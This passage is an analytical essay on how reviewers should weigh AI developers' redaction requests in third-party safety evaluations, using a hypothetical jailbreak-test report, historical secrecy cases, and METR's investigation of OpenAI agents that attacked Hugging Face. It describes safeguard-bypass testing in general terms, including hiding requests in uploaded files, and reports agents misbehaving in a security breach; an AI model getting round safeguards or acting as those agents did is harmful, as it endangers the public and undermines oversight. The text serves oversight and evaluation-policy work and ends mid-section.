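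The public-record test has the longest history. The rules for the Smyth Report allowed facts that competent scientists already knew, and American agencies do not typically use the mosaic theory to withhold what anyone can find online. The test overlaps with the "cannot do now" part of the new-ability question, but it is worth applying separately because a reviewer can check the answer with an afternoon's search, without relying on the developer.

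The test gives the wrong answer when a report picks out which public facts are useful to an attacker. Suppose an online forum lists 300 prompts that people have used against various models, and only two still work. An evaluator who prints those two has published no new prompts, but has saved an attacker from trying the other 298.

In March 2026, while Anthropic was reviewing METR's draft, METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 in scale and training. In the published review, METR still said that these differences might be too large for the older model's good behaviour to provide strong reassurance about the newer one. This contradicts Anthropic's view of the evidence, and readers can understand the disagreement without the technical details.

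Rewording can weaken a finding until it is harmless to the developer as well. "The filter missed 40% of dangerous requests" might become "the filter has room for improvement", and a developer could argue that the conclusion is unchanged. To check, the reviewer can show the new wording to someone who has not read the original and ask how serious the problem sounds. Sometimes no adequate wording exists, as METR found with some of Anthropic's cuts in November 2026.

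The end-date test comes from nuclear plant rules, which require officials to reconsider whether a weakness should stay secret once the plant has corrected it. Some AI secrets also have a natural end. METR (2026) sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, and in the most restrictive cases staff refer to unreleased models only by codenames. Much of that secrecy should become unnecessary when the developer releases the model.

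But a developer can tie secrecy to an event that never happens. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal model called Model 2, somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, that the company has no plans to release. A reviewer who agreed to keep findings about such a model secret "until release" would have agreed to permanent secrecy. The reviewer should therefore attach a calendar date to any event that the developer controls. The test can also wrongly favor disclosure, since a new route to a biological weapon should stay out of a report even though the need for secrecy has no end date.

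The reviewer applies the questions in order, starting with whether the passage would give someone a new ability. If the developer cannot name who would gain it and what they could do with it, the reviewer publishes the passage after the usual corrections of fact. If the developer can, the reviewer checks whether the detail is already public, then looks for a safer wording, and sets an end date for withholding anything still left out.

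The reviewer should also check the developer's technical answers, which may be wrong even when they are honest. In 2025 Anthropic told METR that training had put negligible pressure on what its model wrote in its chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

### A sample report with ten statements

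Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model's safeguards prevent it from helping with biological weapons. Customers can reach the model only through the developer's website, where they can also upload files. The evaluator makes 200 attempts to get a dangerous answer. It also fine-tunes a version without safeguards, to find out how much the model knows. Its draft contains these statements, all invented:

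1. The evaluator rates the risk as moderate, while the developer had rated it as low.
2. "12 of 200 attempts got past the safeguard."
3. The draft prints the exact prompts used in those 12 attempts.
4. In all 12, the tester hid part of the request in an uploaded file.
5. The draft lists the fine-tuning settings, such as the number of training steps and how much each one changed the model.
6. The developer's own threshold allows no more than 2% of attempts to succeed, and the model missed it.
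7. The same 200 attempts succeeded only 3 times against a rival's model.
8. The safeguard does not read uploaded files, and the developer has not yet repaired this.
9. The draft gives the amount of computing that the developer used to train the model.
10. The evaluator had only two days with the model.

The developer objects to all ten and cites security every time. In earlier reports it published its risk ratings, its safeguards' success rates and the thresholds it had met, but never its prompts, training settings or compute. A dash in the table means the reviewer need not ask the question, because nobody gains a new ability.

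| Statement | New ability? | Same cut if favourable? | Already public? | Can be reworded? | End date? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Overall rating | No | No | – | – | – | Reputationally damaging: publish |
| 2. 12 of 200 | No | No | – | – | – | Reputationally damaging: publish |
| 3. Exact prompts | Yes, for attackers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, after repair | Security-sensitive: withhold, then retest |
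| 4. Class of method | Yes, for attackers | No | No | Yes | Yes, after repair | Security-sensitive for now: publish a vaguer version |
| 5. Fine-tuning settings | Yes, but for whom is disputed | Yes | No | Yes | No | Category disputed: publish the rough amount only |
| 6. Missed threshold | No | No | – | – | – | Reputationally damaging: publish |
| 7. Comparison with a rival | No | No | – | – | – | Reputationally damaging: correct or drop |
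| 8. Unfixed weakness | Yes, for attackers | No | No | Yes | Yes, after repair | Security-sensitive: withhold until repaired |
| 9. Training compute | Yes, for competitors | Yes | No | Yes | No | Commercial secret: withhold |
| 10. Two days of access | No | No | – | – | – | Reputationally damaging: publish |

The developer is right that three of the items are security-sensitive: the prompts, the class of method and the unfixed weakness. It has a commercial reason to withhold the compute figure and arguably some reason to withhold the settings. It has no good reason to keep the other five secret.

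The overall rating, the failure count, the missed threshold and the short access period are easy to classify as reputationally damaging rather than security-sensitive. At most, the failure count encourages attackers slightly. METR's published finding on Anthropic's warning threshold is a real example of the same kind of statement.

Reviewers have also published the limits on their access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their review was "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no redactions.

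The exact prompts are sensitive here because they still work, but not all prompts are sensitive. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic printed the full prompt it used to have Claude Opus 4.5 score training tasks for anything that might encourage a model to seek power. Nobody can use that prompt to get past a safeguard, and because it was printed, any reader can judge whether METR was right to suggest a clearer wording.

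The swap test gives the wrong result for the unfixed weakness. The developer would gladly have published that its safeguard reads every uploaded file, and it wants to hide that the safeguard does not. The answer to the swap question is therefore no, but the cut is correct because only the second statement would help an attacker. The reviewer can print "we found a gap in the safeguard that the developer has not yet repaired" and set a date for adding where the gap is.

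The evaluator can leave out the compute figure because Anthropic gives compute as an example of commercially sensitive information and no conclusion in the sample report depends on the figure. If the evaluator had relied on it, as METR did on the effective compute estimate in 2025, it would need to tell readers what kind of evidence is missing and how much that evidence mattered.

### The class of method

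An evaluator usually protects a dangerous prompt by naming only the general method. That would not work in the sample report, because anyone who learns that all 12 successes involved an uploaded file can guess the secret in statement 8, that the safeguard does not read files. A reviewer who checks the draft one statement at a time might withhold that weakness but leave in the detail four lines earlier that reveals it. The last step of any review should therefore be to read the redacted draft from beginning to end, as an attacker would.

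A vaguer version might be, "All the successful attempts used one method, which takes little skill." This hides the gap but leaves readers with a misleading count. Suppose the tester used an uploaded file in 15 of the 200 attempts and 12 of those worked, while the other 185 all failed. From the published rate of 6%, a reader would conclude that an attacker needs about 17 tries on average, but someone who knows the method would succeed 80% of the time and usually need only one or two. The published rate also depends on the tester's arbitrary choice of how many attempts used a file. If 100 had, the same safeguard would have failed in around 40% of all attempts.

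The cut is material because readers of the full draft would be much more worried than readers of the redacted one. Printing "12 of 15" would correct the impression, but it would also reveal to attackers that a nearly reliable method exists and is worth looking for. If the developer can extend its safeguard to uploaded files within days, the evaluator should hold the whole report until then and publish all the numbers. If the repair will take months, the evaluator should publish now and add a sentence such as "the overall rate greatly understates the risk from someone who knows the best method". That sentence gives attackers some encouragement, but this seems justified because the overall rate would otherwise mislead everyone else.

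Once the developer has closed the gap, it may want the method published, because the best evidence in its favour will then be that the 185 other attempts all failed. If those attempts were independent and similar to one another, the true success rate for that kind of attack is probably below about 1.6%, which would meet the developer's 2% threshold. The evaluator should confirm this with a new test after the repair, since the detail is dangerous to publish before then.

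### The fine-tuning settings

The evaluator fine-tuned a version of the model that exists only on the developer's computers, so an attacker cannot apply the fine-tuning settings to that version. But if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, a customer might use the settings to weaken the public version's refusals. Someone might also use them to improve the dangerous knowledge of a model that anyone can download. A competitor could learn from the settings if the developer's own engineers supplied them, but not if the evaluator copied them from a public guide.

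Three careful reviewers could disagree about whether the settings are security-sensitive, commercially secret or harmless. They would probably still agree to publish the rough amount of fine-tuning and the kind of material used, and to put the exact settings in a private annex.

The evaluator could settle part of the disagreement by applying the settings to a downloadable model, in secure conditions, and comparing the results with those from ordinary published settings. If the settings make the model clearly better at the dangerous tasks, they are security-sensitive. If they make no difference, the developer needs to name another model on which an attacker could use them, or give another reason for cutting them.

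### The comparison with a rival

The developer has a good objection to the comparison, but it concerns accuracy rather than security. The evaluator spent its two days looking for weaknesses in one model, found the gap in file uploads, and then ran the same attempts against the rival. It never looked for gaps in the rival's safeguard, and with two more days it might have found one just as serious. The "12 against 3" result mostly shows that attacks designed for one model's safeguard often fail against another's.

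The comparison also poses a small security risk, as any ranking of safeguards does. Reading it would cut an attacker's average from about 27 attempts (choosing a model at random each time) to about 17. The table's answer is still no, because saving ten attempts gives no new ability to someone who can keep trying. A reviewer who knows that both companies quickly ban users who make such attempts could reasonably change that answer.

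The evaluator can drop the comparison, print it with a clear warning, or test the rival model equally hard. The reviewer should also apply the swap test to the proposed decision. If the developer's model had done better, the comparison would have been just as unfair, but the developer might have wanted to publicise it. An evaluator that drops the unfavourable comparison must also be willing to drop a favourable one produced in the same way.

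### Where two reviewers would still differ

The five questions leave several things to judgement. "Something they cannot do now" has no minimum size, so a reviewer has to decide whether saving an attacker ten attempts, or giving them one extra success in a thousand, counts as an ability. The reviewer also has to judge whether an attacker could guess a missing detail from the remaining text, and the answer will depend on how clever the reviewer imagines the attacker to be. Finally, the reviewer has to decide how much a finding can lose in rewording before it becomes a different finding.

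Two careful reviewers who knew the same facts would probably assign eight of the sample report's ten statements to the same category. They might disagree about the fine-tuning settings and, if bans make each attempt expensive, about the comparison with the rival. They would differ more often over how vaguely to describe the class of method, whether to hold the report for a week, and how soon to retest the prompts. None of those choices would let the developer hide the missed threshold.

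The closest real example is the exchange between METR and Anthropic over the Opus 4.6 report. They agreed that there was reason to withhold material in all five places, but differed over the wording of a label and how much of one passage to release. Their agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because METR knew Anthropic's labels before it gave its own opinion, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Other fields have measured how often people agree when they judge the same material separately.

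Even when two reviewers would cut the same words, the category they choose can matter because it affects whether the words can be published later and who can see them now. If the fine-tuning settings are security-sensitive, a repair or a new filter may make them safe to publish, so the reviewer should ask again after a few months. If they are a commercial secret, no repair will change that, but the reviewer could immediately show them to a government institute that does not compete with the developer. When reviewers cannot agree, they should record both grounds and apply each one's conditions separately, so that the developer cannot wait for the first ground to expire before raising the second.

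## How well reviewers have kept security apart from embarrassment in other fields

American agencies and European drug companies were arguing over what to withhold from the public long before AI evaluation began, and some of their reviewers counted the outcomes. In the two most complete records, a second reader rejected or narrowed most of the secrecy that the first party had requested, although that share is not quite an error rate in either case.

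### Appeals over classified documents

Anyone can ask a US agency to consider releasing a classified document. If the agency refuses, the person can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which President Clinton created in 1995 and which still operates (Information Security Oversight Office, *ISOO Notice 2026-05*, 2026). The panel's members come from agencies that classify documents, and it decides by majority vote. Each time it releases something, it in effect overrules one of its own members (Aftergood, *Declass Panel Helps Overcome Reflexive Secrecy*, 2009).

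The panel has done this often. In its first few years it voted on 151 documents, releasing 54% in full and 29% in part and keeping only 17% entirely secret, according to the Information Security Oversight Office, which administers the panel. By the autumn of 2015 it had reviewed more than 2,400 documents and released more information from about three quarters of them. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017), which gives these later totals, counts 694 documents released in full, or about 29%. A partial release may add very little, since a single extra sentence would count.

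This doesn't mean that agencies get three classification decisions in four wrong. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) reports that a core group of researchers and historians files most of the appeals. They presumably pursue the documents that look most wrongly withheld. Suppose an agency wrongly withholds 100 documents out of 1,000, and researchers appeal 60, including 50 of the wrongly withheld ones. The panel will release 50 of the 60, or 83%, although the agency's error rate is only 10%.

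A document that was dangerous in 1965 may also have become harmless by the time a historian asks for it. The panel could be too cautious as well, because its members have secrets of their own to protect. To find out how often officials misuse classification, someone would have to draw documents at random, including ones no historian has heard of, and have outsiders judge them by the standards that applied when officials classified them.

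The figures are still good evidence for the narrower claim that officials from other agencies usually disagreed with at least part of an agency's decision to keep an old document secret. In the typical appeal, the agency had made that decision after reviewing the document again at the request of a member of the public, and the other officials then read the same pages.

Agencies seem to have learned little from the panel's rulings. Unredacted reports that the rulings have had no appreciable effect on some agencies' practices, and LLRX argues that the government should make agencies treat them as precedent. Most appeals also take many years, although the Information Security Oversight Office reports that the panel ruled on 451 documents in 2014. A historian can wait that long for a document from 1965, but a hospital choosing an AI model needs to learn sooner that the model's safeguards failed,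 because the developer will have replaced the model by the time such an appeal ends.

### The accident report in *United States v. Reynolds*

In October 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment caught fire in the air and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine people, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

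The Air Force refused. Its senior legal officer swore that it could not hand over the material "without seriously hampering national security, flying safety" and the development of secret equipment. It offered instead to let the survivors testify about anything unclassified. The trial court ordered the government to produce the papers so that a judge could check the claim. When the government declined, the court treated negligence as proven and ruled for the widows.

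The Supreme Court reversed that judgment in 1953 without reading the report, relying on sworn statements from two officials. The widows then settled for 75% of what the trial court had awarded them.

In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, found out online that the government had declassified such records, and ordered the ones on the crash. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the records mentioned "secret electronic gear" without detail, and otherwise described the negligence that had caused the accident. The families went back to court and accused the government of fraud.

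The families lost in *Herring v. United States*. Aldisert (2005) wrote for a federal appeals court that they had to show an intentional and egregious fraud on the court itself, which they could not do if the officials' statements had a reasonable, truthful reading. Aldisert found such a reading. The Air Force had objected to releasing anything about the plane's mission "or information concerning its operation or performance". The families thought "its" referred to the secret equipment. Aldisert thought the word more naturally referred to the airplane, and noted that the widows' own lawyers had read it that way in their original Supreme Court brief. On this reading, the Air Force had truthfully claimed secrecy for everything about how the B-29 worked, including how this one caught fire.

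So the court never decided whether the report would have helped an enemy. In a footnote, Aldisert mentioned three details that might have: the name of the electronics squadron, the project's need for a plane that could drop bombs, and the plane's required altitude of 20,000 feet or higher. He added that it was nearly impossible to know what would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier.

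These details had some value. The second could have suggested to a spy that the secret equipment had something to do with bombing. But all three would fit on one line. The Air Force could have blacked out that line and given the widows the account of the fire, or at least let a judge decide whether blacking it out was enough.

The wording of the claim mattered as much as the contents of the report. The Air Force claimed secrecy for the whole operation of the aircraft, so it never had to identify a particular sentence in the report as dangerous. That made the claim hard to test in 1953 and almost impossible to disprove in 2005. The ruling clears the officials of fraud but does not show that they were right to withhold the report.

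### "Sensitive security information" at American airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, can label unclassified material "sensitive security information" (SSI) if its release would be detrimental to transportation security. Federal law forbids officials to use the label to prevent embarrassment. A small office of career staff advises on what qualifies, but the head of the TSA makes the final decision.

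The House Oversight Committee's *Pseudo-Classification of Executive Branch Documents* (2014), a report by its Republican chairman and senior Democrat, concluded that the TSA had misused the Sensitive Security Information (SSI) label to avoid releasing documents. Andrew Colsky, a former director of the SSI office, described "extreme pressure" from senior officials to apply the label to merely embarrassing material about body scanners, though he acknowledged that some of his account was second-hand.

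The committee also had emails about a case in which news organisations had asked for a video of Jason Chaffetz, a congressman, passing through an airport checkpoint. Colsky's office found nothing sensitive in it. The official in charge of airport operations objected, for reasons that Colsky never learned, and the TSA's chief counsel asked how quickly staff could "mask the pat-down". The TSA released the video with the pat-down blurred.

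The TSA also made the opposite mistake, in its own specialists' view, by releasing information that was too sensitive. It posted body scanner images on its blog after the SSI office had labelled them sensitive, because the public was worried about the machines. The department meanwhile withheld 2,000 images from a privacy group. Press officers also told reporters that air marshals had been aboard particular flights, although the SSI office thought this should be kept secret. Kip Hawley, then head of the TSA, defended one such release as having "real and timely security benefits".

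Yet the TSA fired Robert MacLean, an air marshal who in 2003 had revealed a plan to take marshals off flights despite a hijacking threat. The department dropped the plan and called it a mistake. Three years after the disclosure, the TSA labelled the information SSI.

Each of these decisions might be defensible alone, but together they suggest that the TSA judged what was sensitive partly by whether the publicity would be good. The committee relied heavily on the SSI office's former director and former deputy director, who had reason to resent officials who ignored them, but the emails support much of their account. The committee also found that the TSA had made significant improvements since the investigation.

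**The Kennedy airport audit.** In the same month that the committee reported, John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, sent the department a draft audit of computer security at New York's Kennedy airport. The SSI office at the TSA, which is part of the department, marked several passages as sensitive. According to Roth's memos in the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Security Controls for DHS Information Systems at John F. Kennedy* (2015), he appealed to the head of the TSA in November and again in December, and got no reply. In January 2015 the head of the SSI office, which had made the markings, rejected his appeal.

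Roth published the redacted audit with his objections and sent the full text to congressional committees. He called the markings an abuse of the label in the DHS Office of Inspector General's *IG Protests TSA’s Edits of Audit Report* (2015). The TSA maintained that all the information was too sensitive to release, according to Nextgov's *TSA and Inspectors Tussle Over Redactions in JFK Tech Audit* (2015).

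Roth could make most of his argument without guessing the TSA's motives. The department had let his office publish the same or similar wording in audits of the Dallas and Atlanta airports. In the Kennedy draft, the SSI office had marked a table of software weaknesses at two agencies but not the same kind of table about a third. Roth added that the weaknesses were common to virtually all computer systems, and that his auditors, who were specialists in the subject, saw no danger in publishing them.

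The TSA's strongest case for redaction was probably a photograph of an equipment cabinet in a corridor that people could enter from a public area through unsecured doors. Someone who recognised the corridor could have tampered with the equipment. Roth answered that the audit did not give the location and that the TSA could secure the corridor. Delaying publication briefly while the TSA did so would have met both concerns. Roth's memo publicly described the photograph, so the redaction withheld only the image itself.

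In 2016 the TSA redacted six pieces of information from a summary of airport audits, although Roth's office had already published all of them, MeriTalk reports. One example, according to HSToday, came from the Dallas audit and described warning lights in server rooms that showed a battery problem. Roth concluded that the TSA "cannot be trusted to administer the program", as quoted in POGO's *TSA Found to be Abusing Pseudo-Classification System (Again)*.

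In 2015 someone leaked the results of covert tests in which airport screeners had failed 67 times out of 70. Little information of this kind was officially public. Roth told Congress that he could discuss covert tests only in general terms because the audits contained classified information or SSI.

That failure rate of 96% is more useful to an attacker than a similar figure for a chatbot's safeguards. Someone who fails to get past a chatbot's safeguards can usually try again, but a person caught with a weapon at an airport is likely to be arrested. Someone deterred by a guess that the chance of getting caught was 50% might reconsider on learning that it was nearer 4%. But they couldn't learn from the figure what to carry or how to hide it, and if the testers knew the screening procedures well, an ordinary attacker would do worse than they did.

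Vaguer wording would not have helped much, because "screeners missed most of the items" would encourage attackers almost as much as the precise result. The choice was between publishing the result at once and withholding it for a fixed period while the TSA improved its screening. Congress and passengers had a strong claim to know eventually, because they were paying for the screening and relying on it.

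The table compares what happened to some of these facts with their value to an attacker.

| Fact | What happened to it | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners failed 67 of 70 tests | Secret until the leak | Confidence that an attempt would work, but no method |
| Photograph of the equipment cabinet | TSA cut it | A target, if the attacker recognised the corridor |
| Table of common software weaknesses | TSA cut it for two agencies and left it in for a third | Very little |
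| Overheated computer rooms and missing fire protection at Kennedy | Published | Almost nothing |
| The congressman's pat-down | TSA blurred it | Nothing that other passengers could not see at a checkpoint |
| Body scanner images | TSA posted some online | Possibly clues about what the machines miss |

The TSA had trained specialists, an appeals procedure and a written rule against hiding embarrassment. It still cut some of the least useful facts in this table and published one that its own specialists thought dangerous. Roth had no one outside the TSA who could decide the dispute.

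### Redactions in European drug trials

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they seek approval to sell a drug in the European Union. A company can propose to black out commercially confidential information, which the EMA defines as non-public information whose disclosure may undermine the company's legitimate economic interest. A bad trial result also costs a company money, so whether it fits this definition depends on which economic interests count as legitimate.

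The procedure works passage by passage:

1. The company marks the words that it wants to remove and enters them in a justification table, with one table for each document.
2. Beside each entry it gives its reason. Quigley, in a presentation for the EMA, told companies to explain precisely how disclosure would undermine their economic interest, and to avoid redacting entire paragraphs or pages.
3. The EMA accepts or rejects each proposal, using five standard reasons for rejection.
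4. A company that still disagrees can ask the EU's courts to block publication. Until they rule, the EMA publishes a version with the disputed passages blacked out, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2025).

The European Medicines Agency's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers the first year, in which the agency published 3,279 documents on 50 medicines. Companies had proposed 454 commercial redactions. The EMA accepted 109 (24%) and rejected 345 (76%). It could give more than one reason for each rejection:

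| Reason for rejection | Times given |
|---|---|
| The company had not justified the redaction sufficiently | 216 |
| The information was already public | 172 |
| The information had no innovative feature | 61 |
| Disclosure was in the public interest | 57 |
| The justification was irrelevant | 50 |

In half of the rejected cases, the company had asked to hide information that was already public. The EMA inferred that companies were not routinely checking for this before they applied. The TSA made the same mistake, which is one of the easiest for a reviewer to catch because finding a published sentence takes no expertise in drugs or airport security.

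The most common reason for rejection is harder to interpret. A company might have had a real secret but explained it badly, in which case the EMA published something that deserved protection. Companies may also have asked for more than they expected to get. The 76% therefore measures poor explanations and bargaining as well as unjustified secrecy.

The redactions the EMA accepted included details of laboratory methods, drug development plans, terms of supplier contracts, and information about ingredients and manufacturing. Most of these would interest a competitor. None of the categories the EMA lists covers findings about whether a drug worked or whom it harmed, which a company with a disappointing drug would most want to hide. But outsiders can't check the individual decisions, because the EMA does not publish its assessments.

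In the first year, companies proposed commercial redactions in 28 of 54 applications. For Covid-19 medicines, they did so in only 7 of 46, according to Quigley's figures from 2022, and the EMA accepted some of the redactions in 3 of those 7. Companies may have learned from the rejections. They may also have thought it unwise to look secretive about medicines of exceptional public interest.

The review itself seems to reduce redaction. Companies also post trial documents on a separate EU portal, which relies on national authorities to enforce the rules. Citeline's *Sponsors Under Fire For Excessive Data Redactions & Deferrals* reports full-page redactions there, and concern that national authorities do not challenge them. In the EMA's first year, accepted redactions appeared on only 134 of 1.3 million pages. Both systems serve the same industry, but the portal covers different documents, so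 the comparison is only suggestive.

The drug industry group EFPIA suggested that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) could review redactions only when someone requested a document. Most redactions would then have gone unchecked. The EMA's *Key Figures in 2025* reports that the agency published 5,370 clinical documents that year, while all the access requests it received covered just over 1,300 documents.

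Strict review can lead companies to put less in their reports, an effect that the acceptance rate does not measure. According to Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy*, a senior official at the drug company Janssen advised others to keep commercial secrets out of their clinical reports in the first place. Leaving out a manufacturing detail that doctors don't need does no harm. But if companies start leaving out details that regulators or scientists would use, the published reports will have fewer redactions and also less information. An AI developer could likewise respond to a strict release reviewer by telling evaluators less.

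### How often reviewers agree with each other

The appeals panel and the EMA both disagreed with the first reviewer most of the time. These disagreements don't show how often two impartial reviewers would agree, because the first reviewer in each case had an interest in secrecy and the second knew what the first had decided.

An internal TSA memo, cited by the Government Accountability Office in 2005 and quoted by the House committee, described decisions on SSI as "ad-hoc, marked by confusion and disagreement". The memo attributed this to differences in staff members' viewpoint, experience and training. At the time, the TSA had no guidance on what counted as SSI or who could apply the label. Guidance alone did not solve the problem, since the tables in the Kennedy audit were marked inconsistently nine years later.

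The American biosecurity board's 12 to 6 vote on Fouchier's bird flu paper gives a rough idea of how often independent experts agree. Two members picked at random had a 53% chance of having voted the same way, barely more than if they had voted by coin toss. The same members were unanimous about Kawaoka's paper, which suggests that they split over Fouchier's more because the case was hard than because of who was on the board.

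None of these records comes from an experiment in which several reviewers separately mark up the same draft, without knowing the developer's objections or each other's answers. In such an experiment, the overall agreement rate would be misleading, because most passages in most reports are plainly harmless and two reviewers will agree on nearly all of those however badly they handle the rest. If only ten of a draft's 200 passages are worth arguing about, reviewers who disagree on five of the ten still agree on 97.5% of the draft.

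The EMA's figures show how misleading overall agreement can be. Even if companies had asked to redact ten times as many pages as the EMA allowed, the two sides would have agreed on more than 99.9% of all pages in the first year while still disagreeing about three quarters of the proposed redactions. A useful study would report agreement on the disputed passages alone and, separately, how often reviewers agreed on the reason for a cut, since one person may delete a sentence to stop an attacker and another may delete it to spare the developer embarrassment.

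### Which features went with better results, and how far they carry over

The EMA has the best record of these bodies. It makes companies give a reason for each passage they want withheld, reads those passages itself, and does not own the information. It decides before publication, without waiting for anyone to complain. The appeals panel reads the documents and can overrule the agency that classified them, but it acts only when someone appeals, and usually years later. In *Reynolds*, nobody outside the government read the report before the widows settled. In the Kennedy airport case, an outside expert read everything and wrote a detailed objection, but the office he was objecting to made the decision.

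Having an independent reader with the power to decide probably matters most, but four cases that differ in so many ways can't prove it. The EMA also has an easier job than a release reviewer. If it wrongly publishes a manufacturing detail, a company loses some money, whereas a release reviewer who wrongly publishes a working method for getting a virus protocol out of a model may contribute to people's deaths. The release reviewer should accept more than a quarter of the developer's requests if they are well founded.

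The fields resemble AI evaluation to different degrees:

| Field | Main likeness to AI evaluation | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Classified documents | Some of the information is truly dangerous, and those who hold it judge it first | The documents are usually old |
| *Reynolds* | Only the party claiming secrecy knew what the report contained | The widows had a court that could penalise a refusal |
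| Airport security | An outside inspector finds new weaknesses in computer systems, and the inspected body decides on redactions | The inspector has a legal right to investigate and to inform Congress |
| Drug trials | Companies submit their own data and claim that rivals could use it | Companies need the regulator's approval to sell the drug |

The Kennedy audit is the closest match to AI evaluation. Roth was in much the same position as an evaluator working inside an AI developer under an agreement that lets the developer redact, and the disputed passages described the kinds of problems evaluators report: unrepaired software, unlocked doors and controls that nobody had checked. But the TSA could not have ended Roth's access over an audit it disliked. An evaluator whom AI developers admit voluntarily lacks that protection, so it has more reason than Roth did to accept a bad redaction quietly.

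The EMA's advantage over AI evaluators also comes partly from its greater power. In its first year every company complied, even those that had withdrawn their applications, and a company that wanted to stop the EMA from publishing had to go to court. Under the agreements that AI developers signed in 2026, the developer can usually insist on a redaction, and the evaluator can only disclose that the developer insisted.

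## What helps a reviewer hold the line against the developer

A developer without a veto can still influence what an evaluator publishes. It decides which questions the evaluator may study and which records it may see. It can ask for a gentler tone, take weeks to return a draft, or decline to invite the evaluator back. The evaluator knows this and may soften its wording without being asked.

Developers usually put pressure on reviewers in private, so there is little public evidence of it. The fullest record comes from the summer of 2026, when METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems.

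### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms on which its investigators worked at OpenAI. Two of the investigators came from METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood, worked under contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between July 29 and August 16. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The team needed the models to search about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read.

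The agreement guaranteed the investigators only the right to give a general description of the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Nearly everything the investigators learned was non-public, so OpenAI could have cut almost every finding. It cut far less. The published report runs to 91 pages, and much of it is embarrassing for OpenAI.

Where OpenAI did cut something, the two sides looked for a description of the gap that both could accept. A redaction statement on the first page tells readers that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The cuts marked in the text include these:

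| What OpenAI cut | What readers got instead |
|---|---|
| Direct quotations from the models' chains of thought beyond the first 30 (the private version had over 100) | Paraphrases, marked with curly brackets |
| Figures related to the length of the transcripts | A statement that they were extremely long |
| Some context on how the main model was trained and used | A note marking the gap |
| The reasons why one estimate of missing activity was too high | The estimate, and a statement that it was too high |
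| Part of one agent's name | The placeholder "[big]" |

The reason given for all five is "IP" (intellectual property). That is easy to believe for the training details, which a rival could use. It is harder to assess for the agent's name, because readers can't tell whether the missing part reveals something about the model or its settings.

The limit of 30 quotations makes some sense, because a rival might learn a good deal about how a model reasons from a large sample, even if no single quotation is secret. It also gives the developer less room for abuse than a right to strike individual quotations would, as long as the evaluator chooses which 30 to print.

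### Scope, tone, delay and caution

OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13 and to seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed publicly the day before the two sides reached their agreement. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test the models were taking had contributed to their behaviour. This was a fair question, though the answer might also shift some blame from the models to the test.

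The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern. According to The Decoder, METR had wanted investigations of this kind to focus on the motives behind misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, or the company's own inquiry and repair plans. A release reviewer can't restore findings on these subjects, because the investigators were not allowed to look for them.

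Control of the data worked in a similar way. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for what they wanted. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. On August 3 they proposed a much broader set, but said they could go ahead without it if their report clearly described what was missing. OpenAI chose that option because collecting everything would have taken too long.

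In the next draft, on August 7, the team warned that the transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI checked and put the share at roughly 30%. It then invited the team back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, including some the team already had. This raised the share to a little over 90%. Wijk and colleagues do not claim that the warning changed OpenAI's mind, but it may well have helped, because a developer has a reason to fill a gap that it knows readers will learn about.

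OpenAI also gave feedback that went beyond redactions, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of this was probably ordinary editing, but a change in emphasis can affect what readers conclude even if every fact stays in. Suppose "the company missed three warnings" in a draft becomes "the company had three opportunities for earlier detection" in the final version. The new wording describes the same three events but sounds much less serious. A redaction statement would not mention the change, because nobody redacted anything.

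It matters who asks for such changes. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post on the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. Lawyers can judge whether a passage breaks a confidentiality agreement. A communications team normally works to protect the company's reputation, so its approval is a poor test of whether a passage would help an attacker.

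There is no sign that OpenAI stalled METR's report deliberately in August. It returned comments on each draft within one to five days, and the extra time improved the report. But the report came out on August 26, only eight days before OpenAI launched its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and two more slow rounds of comments would have pushed it past the launch. OpenAI also published its own account of the incident on the same day as METR's report. METR had not seen that account, although OpenAI had read METR's drafts.

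The investigators' own caution is the hardest pressure to remove. They wrote in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew a report like theirs might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They stood by their substantive claims but said "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions.

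This caution can be strong even when the developer makes no threat. Suppose an evaluator thinks that one blunt sentence raises its chance of losing the next investigation by five percentage points, and that the next investigation will be as valuable as this one. The sentence is then worth including only if it contributes more than a twentieth of the report's value. Few sentences do, so an evaluator who reasons this way will soften most of the blunt ones.

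### The argument over whether it was independent

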